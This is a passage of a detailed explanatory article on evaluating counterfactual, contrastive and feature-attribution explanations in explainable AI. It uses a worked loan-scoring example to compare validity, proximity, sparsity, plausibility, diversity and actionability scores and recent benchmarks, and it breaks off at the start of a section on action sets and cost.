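# Evaluating counterfactual and contrastive explanations: validity, proximity, actionability and the case for separate criteria

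## What counterfactual, contrastive and attribution explanations are

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to give another output. For example, a bank's customer might learn that the bank would have granted them a loan if they had owed less. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, a field of research that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable. A related kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input to the model, such as income or age, a number for its contribution to the output. Another, contrastive explanation, answers the question "why this outcome and not that one?", and the answer can take any form.

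### An attribution for a refused loan

Consider a bank that scores loan applicants on three features:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.3 × years in job

Income and debt are in units of 10,000 pounds, and the bank approves anyone who scores 2.0 or above. One applicant earns 30,000 pounds, owes 10,000 pounds and has spent 2 years in the job. The applicant's score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.3, so the bank refuses the loan.

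The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Such a split needs a starting point. SHAP, the popular method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average prediction, the best guess for an applicant the bank knows nothing about. It then adds one number per feature to reach the actual prediction. For a linear model with independent features, each number is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

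Suppose that the average applicant earns 40,000 pounds, owes 10,000 pounds and has 5 years in the job, which gives a score of 2.7.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (10,000 pounds) | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Debt (10,000 pounds) | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

The attributions add up to −1.4, the applicant's score of 1.3 minus the average of 2.7. By this measure, the short time in the job accounts for most of the shortfall, the low income for the rest, and the debt for none of it.

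In a nonlinear model, a feature's contribution can depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages the contribution over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, after a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

Correlations between features complicate even the linear case. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the simple formula, which ignores correlations, with a version that accounts for them. If applicants with low incomes also tended to have small debts, the second version could give this applicant's debt a nonzero number. For a bank that has to explain its own model to a refused applicant, Chen and colleagues prefer the simple formula because it assigns credit only to features that the model uses.

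### A counterfactual for the same refusal

If the debt falls from 10,000 pounds to 1,250 while the income and the years in the job stay the same, the score becomes 1.5 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 2.0, and the bank approves the loan. "If you had owed 1,250 pounds, you would have got the loan" is therefore a counterfactual explanation of the refusal, and it changes only the debt, the feature with an attribution of zero.

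Both explanations are correct, because they answer different questions. The attribution accounts for the gap between this applicant and the average one, and since both owe 10,000 pounds, debt cannot be part of that gap. The counterfactual describes a way to cross the bank's threshold, and paying off debt does that whatever other people owe. If the attribution is repeated with the approved version of the applicant as the starting point instead of the average applicant, debt accounts for the whole difference of 0.7. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) develops this combination by dividing the change in output between an input and its counterfactual among the features that changed.

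Conversely, a feature can have a large attribution but no bearing on the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) traces this mismatch to the difference between a score and a decision. In one of its examples, three features A₁, A₂ and A₃ are each either 0 or 1, and the system decides "yes" when A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. With all three features at 1, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest value, but setting it to 0 only lowers the score to 2, so the decision is still "yes". The decision changes only if both A₁ and A₂ are set to 0.

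Computing the attributions for the decision itself removes that error, since A₃ gets zero and the other two features get 0.5 each. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a second system, which decides "yes" only when A₁ and A₂ are both 1, produces the same attributions. Reversing the decision requires changing both features in the first system but only either one in the second, so someone who saw only the attributions could not tell the two systems apart.

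How much the two kinds of explanation differ depends on which changes the counterfactual method may consider. Fernández-Loría and colleagues replace features with preset values, such as the average, and look for the smallest sets of replacements that reverse the decision. In the loan example, using the average debt leaves the score unchanged, using the average income raises it only to 1.8, and using the average time in the job raises it to 2.2. Only the last change reverses the decision, so their method would name the years in the job, which is also the feature with the largest attribution. A search would find the debt counterfactual only if it could go beyond the average.

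### Fact and foil

Philosophers studied how an explanation depends on the question long before machine learning researchers did. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government's failure to stock enough food. Both causes are real, but the peasant is asking why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why there is one in India rather than in other countries. Lipton calls the alternative in such a question the foil.

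Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought the terms "fact" and "foil" to AI research from a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. A why-question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact, the event that occurred, and Q is the foil, the event that did not. People often leave the foil unspoken, but listeners are good at guessing it.

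On Lipton's account, a good answer to a contrastive question cites a cause of the fact and has no counterpart to that cause in the foil. Steroids explain why Johnson rather than Christie won the race only if Johnson took them and Christie did not. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) applies the same test to an image classifier that has labelled a picture as a crow. An attribution might highlight the beak, feathers and wings, but that is a poor answer to why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies have all of these too. A better answer would mention that the bird lacks a magpie's white colouring.

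Some philosophers doubt that every why-question works like this. As Miller recounts, Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means no more than "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering the second question requires much more, since it takes a full account of P and another of why Q did not happen, which is not what the person asking wants. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that questions asked out of plain curiosity may have no foil.

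For the loan applicant, the fact is the refusal and the foil is approval. The applicant doesn't need to name the foil when there are only two possible outcomes, but if the bank could also offer a smaller loan, the applicant would have to say which alternative the question is about. The foil is easy to confuse with the counterfactual. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a hypothetical outcome, from the counterfactual, which is a hypothetical change in the causes. In this example, the counterfactual is a debt of 1,250 pounds.

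An explanation can be contrastive without describing a changed input. The applicant might ask why the bank approved a neighbour with the same income and debt, and the answer could cite the neighbour's longer time in the job. Conversely, Miller observes that most AI methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual but not contrastive, because they do not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil.

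Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features for which some change in values would alter the prediction. For the loan applicant, "debt" alone would count, without an amount. A counterfactual explanation, as the paper defines it, also specifies the new values and guarantees the altered prediction even when certain other features vary. The paper uses "contrastive" more narrowly than Lipton and Miller, who apply it to any answer to a "why this and not that?" question.

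### Counterfactuals as an optimisation problem

The usual machine-learning form of the counterfactual explanation goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper discusses the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, and whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. It proposes explaining such decisions without describing the inner workings of the model. In its example, which is also about a loan, the bank turned the applicant down because their income was £30,000, and would have made an offer at £45,000.

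Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation of this kind should help people understand why the system reached the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result in future. The debt counterfactual could serve all three aims. It shows the applicant that the bank's figure for debt mattered. If that figure is wrong, the applicant can dispute it. If it is right, paying off 8,750 pounds would be enough, provided the bank keeps the same model and nothing else about the applicant changes.

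To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the model outputs exactly y′. The second is the distance between the original and changed inputs. The number λ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance, and Wachter and colleagues raise it step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

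They suggest measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how widely its values vary in the data, and adding up the results. A change of 1,000 pounds then adds little to the distance where incomes vary widely. This measure also tends to favour solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

In the loan model, suppose that the median absolute deviation is 10,000 pounds for income and for debt, and one year for time in the job. Relative to these deviations, raising the score by a point takes a smaller change in debt than in either other feature, so the search changes only the debt. With a target of 2.0 and λ = 1, it lowers the debt only to about 9,060 pounds, for a score of 1.38. With λ = 10, the debt falls to about 2,030 pounds and the score reaches 1.94. With λ = 100, the figures are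 1,330 pounds and 1.994, and as λ grows further the debt approaches 1,250 pounds. The bank would still refuse the loan at 1.994, so users of the method have to check the decision as well as the size of the loss.

David Martens and Foster Provost developed an earlier form of counterfactual explanation for document classification, which explains a classification by the words whose removal would change it. Wachter and colleagues name this work as the closest to their own but consider it tied to text because it relies on removing words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, call this a mistake because removing a word is one case of replacing a feature's value, and the same framework works for incomes or debts.

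The formula requires a prediction near the target and a small change, but trials by Wachter and colleagues showed that these requirements are not always enough. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, with race coded as 0 or 1. When they used an ordinary squared distance, the search returned counterfactual students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. They had to force the variable to be either 0 or 1.

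Later researchers have turned such problems into explicit criteria. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, a description of a software package of that name, list six:

- validity: the model gives the desired output for the changed input;
- proximity: the changed input is close to the original;
- sparsity: few features change;
- plausibility: the changed input is realistic, given the data;
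- actionability: the changes leave fixed features, such as country of birth, alone and stay within a feasible range;
- causality: the changes respect the causal relations between features.

Validity and proximity can conflict. Dandl and colleagues note that an input close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, so a search limited to close inputs may not reach the desired prediction.

### Tests with and without people

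A computer can check some of these criteria by itself. For example, one line of code can confirm that a debt of 1,250 pounds gives a score of 2.0. Whether the explanation is useful to the applicant is a separate question. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) drew this distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and most later work relies on it.

They describe two kinds of test with people. In an application-grounded test, the explanation's intended users carry out the real task, or part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help. A human-grounded test is simpler and cheaper, and laypeople can take part. The researcher may ask them to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output, or to say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. The last task resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a researcher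 could equally set it for people who have seen only attributions.

A functionally-grounded test evaluates explanations without human participants, using a formal measure such as the number of features in the explanation as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. These tests cost far less than user studies.

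However, people cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful, that is, accurate about what the model does. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic scores, that a strange-looking explanation may mean that the explanation method is faulty or that it is accurately describing a faulty model, and that a person looking at the explanation cannot tell which. An explanation can also convince people without being faithful. The review therefore recommends testing comprehensibility with people and faithfulness without them.

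Researchers disagree about which criteria matter for a counterfactual explanation, since a nearby input that changes the decision may still be unrealistic, impossible for the applicant to achieve, or hard to understand. They also disagree about whether counterfactuals need separate criteria from attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues compare 30 earlier reviews, of which five deal only with feature attributions and two only with counterfactuals. By contrast, they sort measures from 362 publications into a single framework for explanations of every type.

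## Judging a counterfactual by the changed input

Most benchmarks of counterfactual methods involve no human participants. A program runs each method on the same models and data, then computes scores from the results. The case for doing this starts from the definition of a counterfactual. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) treats the closest counterfactual as the solution of a search problem:

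minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = c

Here c is the response the person wants, and the other symbols are as before. For the loan applicant, the condition is a score of at least 2.0. Once a researcher has chosen d, there is a smallest possible distance, and anyone who has the model, the data and both inputs can check how close a method came to that minimum.

Sometimes a computer can find that smallest distance exactly. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* shows that if the model is linear and the distance is a weighted sum of absolute changes, the search becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The loan model is linear, and the smallest change that reaches 2.0 is owing 8,750 pounds less, a distance of 0.875 in the model's units (10,000 pounds and years). A method that raised the income by 14,000 pounds instead would also get the loan approved, but at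 a distance of 1.4, which is 60% further than necessary.

Computed scores also allow very large comparisons. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) scored 160,000 explanations, far more than people could have rated.

Judging the changed input depends on choosing a suitable distance. Wachter and colleagues called theirs a "sensible first choice", which users should adapt to the subject and the task. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) holds that the choice of distance affects which counterfactual a search finds, while the choice of optimisation algorithm does not. That is true if the algorithm finds the exact solution, but a real search can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore started each search from several random points and kept the best result. A poor score may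 reflect the algorithm as well as the problem it was solving.

### Validity

The simplest validity score is the share of counterfactuals that get the desired output. Dandl and colleagues use a graded version, in which Y′ is the range of outputs the person would accept:

validity loss = 0 if f(x′) is in Y′; otherwise, the distance from f(x′) to the nearest value in Y′

The earlier search that ended at a score of 1.994, for example, has a loss of 0.006. Grading helps a search algorithm because it shows which of two failures is closer to success. But a benchmark that averages the loss can make a method that always narrowly fails look almost perfect.

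Neither version depends on how the change altered the output. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to deceive a model, can pass the same test.

Some methods also return nothing for certain inputs. The share of inputs for which a method finds a counterfactual is its coverage, and low coverage can distort every other score. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, tested nine methods on four datasets. On the Compas dataset, ActionableRecourse had the best proximity and sparsity of the nine, but its coverage rounded to zero, so its averages described only the few of the 250 test cases for which it had found a counterfactual. Brughmans and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the methods on every case and putting any method that finds nothing last.

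### Proximity and sparsity

Four distances are common in this literature. In the formulas below, j runs over the p features, and MAD is the median absolute deviation.

- L1: Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|
- L2: √Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²
- scaled L1: Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ
- Gower: (1/p) Σ δⱼ, where δⱼ is |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| divided by the feature's range in the data. For a category, such as the purpose of the loan, δⱼ is 1 if the value changes and 0 if it does not.

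Sparsity is a count of the features that differ, or that count divided by p.

The median absolute deviations in the earlier example make the scaled and unscaled L1 distances the same. Suppose instead the deviations are 10,000 pounds for income, 5,000 pounds for debt and two years for time in the job. For the Gower distance, suppose the bank's records cover a range of 100,000 pounds in income, 50,000 pounds in debt and 40 years in the job. Each change in the table brings the applicant's score to exactly 2.0.

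| Change | L1 | L2 | Scaled L1 | Gower | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +14,000 pounds | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.047 | 1 |
| Debt −8,750 pounds | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.058 | 1 |
| Years in job +2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 0.019 | 1 |
| Income +3,571 pounds, debt −5,714 pounds, years +0.21 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.61 | 0.052 | 3 |

The unscaled distances depend on the units. If the bank recorded time in the job in months, the third change would have a distance of 28 instead of 2.33. Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation removes this dependence, because changing the units multiplies both by the same factor.

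However, the scaled distance depends on the bank's other customers. Among the three single changes, paying off debt is the nearest by the unscaled distance and the furthest by the scaled one, even though the applicant and the model are the same in both columns. Each unit of scaled distance moves the score by the feature's weight multiplied by its deviation, which is 0.5 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.6 for years in the job. Changing the years therefore gains the missing 0.7 over the shortest scaled distance. The formula also fails if more than half of the customers share a value, such as having no previous defaults, because the deviation is then zero.

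The Gower distance handles categories, but it treats every change of category as equal to crossing the whole range of a numerical feature. It is also sensitive to extreme records. If one customer's income stretched the income range to a million pounds, the distance of the income change would fall from 0.047 to 0.005, making that change the nearest of the four, while the median absolute deviation would hardly change.

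The L1-nearest counterfactual changes only the applicant's debt. The L2-nearest counterfactual changes every feature in proportion to its weight in the model, so the applicant earns 3,571 pounds more, owes 5,714 pounds less and waits about two and a half months. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference geometrically. With two features, the points at a given L1 distance from the applicant form a diamond, and the points at a given L2 distance form a circle. As the diamond grows, it tends to meet the approval line at a corner, where only one feature has changed. The circle usually meets the line at a point where both have changed.

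None of these distances takes account of correlations between features. The Mahalanobis distance does, by using the covariance matrix V of the data:

√((x − x′)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x′))

Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 3.16, because few people in the data have a high value for one feature and a low value for the other.

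The usual argument for sparsity is that people can keep only a few things in mind. Brughmans and colleagues trace it to psychological research that put the limit at five to nine pieces of information. They also note that the measure is rough, since a pay rise of 200 dollars and one of 10,000 dollars both count as one change. In the loan example, the three single changes are equally sparse.

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, warns in its online catalogue of evaluation measures that the choice of distance has a significant effect on results. Brughmans and colleagues ranked ten methods by four distances, L1 and L2 with two kinds of scaling each, and the correlations between the rankings were all above 0.9. This seems to contradict the warning, but the choice of distance can decide which change an applicant hears about, as in the loan example, even if it rarely alters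 which method comes out ahead in a benchmark. The experiments also left out unscaled distances and scaling by the median absolute deviation, so they did not test the contrast in the table.

### Plausibility

A small change can still produce an applicant unlike any the bank has seen. Plausibility scores therefore compare the changed input with the data. Dandl and colleagues use a weighted average of its Gower distances to the k nearest records:

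Σ wᵢ d(x′, x⁽ⁱ⁾), where x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᵏ⁾ are the nearest records and the weights wᵢ add up to 1

Suppose the bank has two approved applicants who resemble the refused one. Applicant A earns 35,000 pounds, owes 5,000 pounds and has 3 years in the job, and applicant B earns 30,000 pounds, owes 11,000 pounds and has 5 years in the job. With k = 1, the counterfactual with more years in the job is 0.012 away from B. The one that changes all three features is 0.016 away from A, the debt counterfactual is 0.050 away from A and the income counterfactual is 0.072 away from A. The debt counterfactual had the smallest L1 distance from the refused applicant, but it is about four times as far from a real case as the one with more years in the job.

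This score can miss unrealistic combinations of values. If the bank also recorded age, a counterfactual might describe a 22-year-old with ten years in the job. Hardly anyone starts a job at 12, but the counterfactual would appear plausible because it would be close to the record of a 26-year-old with ten years in the job.

A given distance also means different things in different parts of the data. Being 5,000 pounds away from the nearest record is unusual among people on low incomes and ordinary among the very rich. The local outlier factor corrects for this:

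LOF(x′) = average density around the k nearest records / density around x′

The density around a point is, roughly, the inverse of its average distance to its neighbours. A value near 1 means that x′ is in an area as crowded as its neighbours', and a much larger value marks it as an outlier. However, a counterfactual in the middle of a small cluster of odd or mistaken records also gets a value near 1.

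A third approach trains a model to estimate how common each combination of features is, and uses the logarithm of its estimate:

log p(x′ | desired class)

Higher values from the density model are better. The model can detect unusual combinations of features that a distance measure would miss, if it has learned them. But its values depend on the number of features and their scale, so they cannot be compared across datasets.

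Brughmans and colleagues use another measure, the error of an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. After training on the bank's records, it should rebuild an applicant's data more accurately if similar applicants appear in those records.

The plausibility measures agree with one another much less than the distance measures do. When Brughmans and colleagues compared the autoencoder error with the distance to the five nearest records and two other plausibility measures, the rank correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.75. A claim that one method gives more plausible counterfactuals than another therefore needs support from more than one measure.

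### Diversity

Some methods return several counterfactuals, which Dandl and colleagues prefer because a set is more likely to include an option that suits preferences the user has not stated. A set of near-copies would not help, so researchers also score how much the counterfactuals differ, for example by the average distance between all pairs. For the three single changes in the loan example, the L1 distances between pairs are 2.28, 3.21 and 3.73, which average 3.07.

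DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, is a method that uses a determinant instead. It builds a matrix K from the distances between the counterfactuals c₁, c₂ and so on:

diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two counterfactuals, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)². The pair that changes the debt and the years in the job scores 0.94. A pair in which one lowers the debt to 1,250 pounds and the other to 1,150 pounds scores 0.02, since the second option adds almost nothing.

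Both scores rise with distance even when the resulting counterfactual is useless. If the income counterfactual required an extra million pounds instead of 14,000, the average distance would jump from 3.07 to about 69. The determinant would rise only from 0.84 to 0.94, because it cannot exceed 1. A diversity score therefore makes sense only alongside proximity or plausibility scores for each member of the set.

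### Benchmarks

According to Stępka and colleagues, most papers that introduce a counterfactual method do not compare it with earlier ones on benchmark data. They name one survey as a rare exception. Stefanowski (2026) cites the same survey in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* and concludes from it that no single method is best.

CARLA, a software library from 2021, made comparisons easier by putting a range of methods, datasets and measures in one place. But Dandl and colleagues note that it runs each method's original code, which often accepts only models built with particular software. It also leaves the choice of models, data preparation and constraints to the user, so two studies that use CARLA may still not be comparable.

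Brughmans and colleagues tested ten methods on 40 datasets and two types of model, a neural network and a random forest, with 200 explanations for each combination. Four of the methods were versions of their own, NICE, which starts by finding the nearest record that the model correctly places in the other class. The basic version returns that record as the counterfactual. The other three copy its values into the original input one feature at a time until the prediction changes. At each step, they choose the feature with the largest gain in the model's score relative to the loss in sparsity, proximity or plausibility, depending on the version.

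All four versions had 100% coverage, because copying every value produces a record that is already in the other class. Among the rival methods, only the What-If Tool, which also returns a real record, reached 100%. The versions that optimise sparsity and proximity came first on those two criteria. The basic version and the What-If Tool did best or tied for best on plausibility.

The largest recent benchmark, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), tests 14 methods on 18 datasets, of which 13 involve classification and five involve predicting a number. It holds the data preparation and models fixed and uses five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data at a time. It measures validity by the success rate, proximity by the Euclidean (L2) distance or a mixed distance for data with categories, sparsity by the fraction of features changed, and plausibility by the likelihood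 under a density model. Before computing distances, it rescales each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, so extreme records can affect its proximity scores just as they affect the Gower distance.

No method won on every criterion. The table lists the main results for methods that explain one classification at a time.

| Method | Approach | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | density model | near-perfect validity, high plausibility | not the closest |
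| CCHVAE | autoencoder | near-perfect validity, high plausibility, fast (12 seconds on average) | not the closest |
| CADEX | constrained adversarial examples | closest counterfactuals | lower plausibility, moderate validity on data with categories |
| DiCE | optimised set of diverse counterfactuals | fewest features changed | lower plausibility |
| CEGP | guidance from typical cases | few features changed | slow (474 seconds on average) |
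| SACE | adaptation of past cases | close to the data | far from the original input |

It can be unclear which method is best even on a single criterion. Furman and colleagues report high likelihoods for PPCEF and CCHVAE in their results, but conclude that SACE stays closest to the data.

The benchmark also covers methods that look for one explanation for many people. AReS, which searches for a single fixed change that works for everyone, reached a validity of only 0.17 on Adult, a census dataset about income. T-CREx, which explains subgroups, gave closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE when it succeeded, but it rarely succeeded, which is another instance of the coverage problem.

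For models that predict numbers, the method of Wachter and colleagues did better on every criterion than the only other method tested. Both methods had to raise the prediction by 20% of its range, and both missed that target by about 10% of the range on average. This error is large, at half the requested increase, but comparing the methods only with each other would hide it.

Furman and colleagues list actionability as a desirable property, and their software stores which features may change and within what limits. But actionability is not one of the four properties they score, so their scores cannot show that methods produce actionable explanations, although they describe their evaluation as ensuring this.

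### Conflicts between the criteria

The criteria conflict partly because the nearest counterfactual lies at the edge of approval. Stępka and colleagues contrast proximity with discriminative power, the share of the k nearest records that the model places in the same class as the counterfactual. For an applicant who scores exactly 2.0, some of the nearest records may well be refusals. Moving the counterfactual further into the approved region raises its discriminative power but also its distance from the original applicant.

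Proximity and sparsity usually go together. In the experiments by Brughmans and colleagues, ranks on the two criteria had correlations of 0.76 to 0.85. The main conflict was between these two and plausibility. In one example from the Adult dataset, the model predicted that a 52-year-old woman who worked 60 hours a week and had no capital gains earned less than 50,000 dollars a year. The versions of NICE that optimise sparsity and proximity changed only her capital gains, to 5,178 dollars. The plausible version also raised her age to 54, probably because people with larger capital gains tend to be older. The basic version returned a real record, which also reduced her working week to 50 hours.

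Many methods handle such conflicts with a weighted sum, like the formula with λ in Wachter and colleagues. Someone has to choose the weights in advance, but there is no obvious way to decide whether a slightly more typical applicant justifies changing one more feature.

The alternative is to keep the Pareto front, the set of counterfactuals that no other counterfactual dominates. One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Dandl and colleagues include a method of this kind, MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), in their software. It starts with a population of candidate inputs and repeatedly combines and mutates them, using validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as four separate objectives. It then returns all the candidates that no other candidate dominates, so the user can weigh the criteria after seeing the options.

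The four counterfactuals in the loan example can be compared on L1 distance from the original, number of features changed, and plausibility, measured as distance to the nearest approved applicant. The debt counterfactual dominates the income one because it is closer to the original, changes no more features and is more plausible. The debt, extra-years and three-feature counterfactuals all stay on the Pareto front. Debt has the smallest L1 distance, extra years is the most plausible, and the three-feature change is more plausible than debt and closer to the original than extra years.

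But with the scaled L1 distance, the counterfactual with more years in the job dominates all the others, so the front shrinks to a single option. A Pareto front removes the need to weight the criteria, but it still depends on how the researcher measures each one.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with the Pareto front. Dandl and colleagues see offering several options as an advantage. Stępka and colleagues object that too many options make it harder for people to choose well, and propose a procedure for selecting one. They generate counterfactuals with nine methods, discard those that are invalid or change fixed features, and keep the Pareto front. They then apply the ideal point method, where the ideal point combines the best value any candidate achieved on each criterion. Usually no candidate achieves all of these values, so they select the closest one.

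For a 24-year-old in the Adult dataset, the nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals. Five were invalid, and another 18 changed the person's race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, only 13 were on the Pareto front. The procedure chose one that changed only the person's capital gains, from $0 to $17,327, but its criteria did not include whether the person could achieve such a gain.

Across the four datasets, discarding dominated candidates removed 83% of the valid ones that left fixed features unchanged. Stępka and colleagues acknowledge that one variant of the ideal point method, used in the final step, makes the same choices as an equally weighted sum of the criteria once each is scaled from 0 to 1. That variant had the best average rank on three of the four datasets. Leaving out the user's preferences thus amounted to assuming that the user cares equally about each criterion.

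To test this assumption, they simulated users with 136 different combinations of weights for proximity, plausibility and discriminative power. On the Adult dataset, their procedure gave the best choice for about 85% of the combinations, and the exceptions were mainly those with nearly all the weight on one criterion. The compromise therefore suits many possible weights, but the simulation cannot establish whether real users have such weights or care about these three criteria at all.

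### Scoring methods on what they optimise

Stefanowski raises a more general problem. Researchers design counterfactual methods to satisfy particular measures, often by including those measures in the formula the method minimises. They then report, unsurprisingly, that the new method does better than its predecessors on selected measures.

Comparing the basic version of NICE with the What-If Tool isolates this effect. Both return the nearest real record with a different prediction, and they differ only in their distance and in NICE's requirement that the model classify the record correctly. NICE divides each numerical change by the feature's range, while the What-If Tool divides it by the standard deviation. With the neural network, each method had a better average rank than the other when Brughmans and colleagues scaled the L1 distance the way that method does. NICE ranked better when they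 used the range (5.10 against 5.34), and the What-If Tool ranked better when they used the standard deviation (4.96 against 5.37).

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with NICE and the What-If Tool's method on six datasets, partly by hypervolume. This is the volume between a set of counterfactuals and a worst possible point, with each criterion as a dimension, so a larger volume means a better set overall. MOC had the highest hypervolume, closely followed by NICE. But MOC optimises the same criteria, and in this experiment it kept searching until its hypervolume stopped improving. The benchmark by Furman and colleagues scores plausibility with a normalising flow, a type of density model. PPCEF, one of the highest-scoring methods, also uses a normalising flow to generate its counterfactuals, and two of PPCEF's developers co-wrote the benchmark.

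The scores still have value despite this objection. If an applicant wants the smallest possible change, a method that minimises the change deserves a good score. The objection applies even less to validity, since a method can score well on it only by getting the desired output. The objection matters most for plausibility, where every score stands in for a judgement about what is realistic, and a method can raise its score without producing more realistic inputs.

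One remedy is to score methods on measures that they did not optimise. Brughmans and colleagues did this because the autoencoder error favoured the plausible version of NICE, the only method in the comparison that optimises it. With the random forest, that version tied for first on the autoencoder error but came third on the distance to the five nearest records and the two other plausibility measures, behind the basic version and the What-If Tool. The new measures can also favour particular methods. A method that returns a real record has an advantage on any score based on the distance to real records, because the nearest one may be the counterfactual itself.

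Moreira and colleagues go further and argue that proximity and sparsity alone are poor indicators of quality. They tested four methods on five datasets with a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network. GrowingSpheres did best on proximity and sparsity, but they judged DiCE the best overall because it met their plausibility criterion. By plausibility they mean mainly that features such as gender and race stay the same, which is closer to what other researchers call actionability. That explains why DiCE counts as plausible in their study, while Furman and colleagues, who measure how common the changed input is, find its counterfactuals less realistic than those of other methods.

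Moreira and colleagues doubt that adding the missing criterion to the list of computed scores would be enough. They recommend that someone who knows the subject also examine the counterfactuals, for example by comparing the paths that the original and changed inputs take through a decision tree. This can reveal that a prediction changed because of a biased split in the tree, even when the counterfactual is close to the original and changes only one feature.

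## Judging a counterfactual by what a person can do with it

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand, contest or change a decision. Researchers who focus on the last aim treat a counterfactual as advice, so they consider even the nearest valid change useless if the person cannot make it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. They argue that models should offer it in lending, hiring and other areas where people ought to have some power over decisions that affect them. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that an ordinary counterfactual shows people which feature values would change the decision, but not how to reach them.

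The loan applicant could earn 14,000 pounds more, owe 8,750 pounds less, or stay 2.33 years longer in the job. Paying off debt is the nearest of these changes by unscaled distance. But an applicant without savings cannot do it, while almost anyone with a steady job can wait.

### Four meanings of actionability

Researchers use the word "actionable" for several properties, and a counterfactual can have one without the others.

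| Property | Loan example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable features stay fixed | country of birth | share of counterfactuals that leave these features alone |
| Changes keep to allowed directions and ranges | debt cannot fall below zero | share of counterfactuals that break no constraint |
| The change costs the person little | paying off 8,750 pounds may be harder than waiting | a cost function, with a weight for each feature |
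| The change is causally feasible | time in the job also affects pay | whether the output is still the desired one after all knock-on effects |

Once someone has listed the constraints, it is easy to compute the share of valid counterfactuals that satisfy them. In the experiment by Stępka and colleagues, 77% of the valid counterfactuals for the 24-year-old did not change race, sex or native country.

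*Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) scores actionability as the percentage of changes that fall on features the user has agreed to change. This can be too generous. A counterfactual that changes three features scores 67% if the user can change only two of them, even though the user cannot carry it out. The paper also uses a stricter yes-or-no measure, feasibility, which requires a counterfactual to be valid, plausible and actionable.

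### Action sets and cost

Ustun and colleagues build the constraints into the search itself:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

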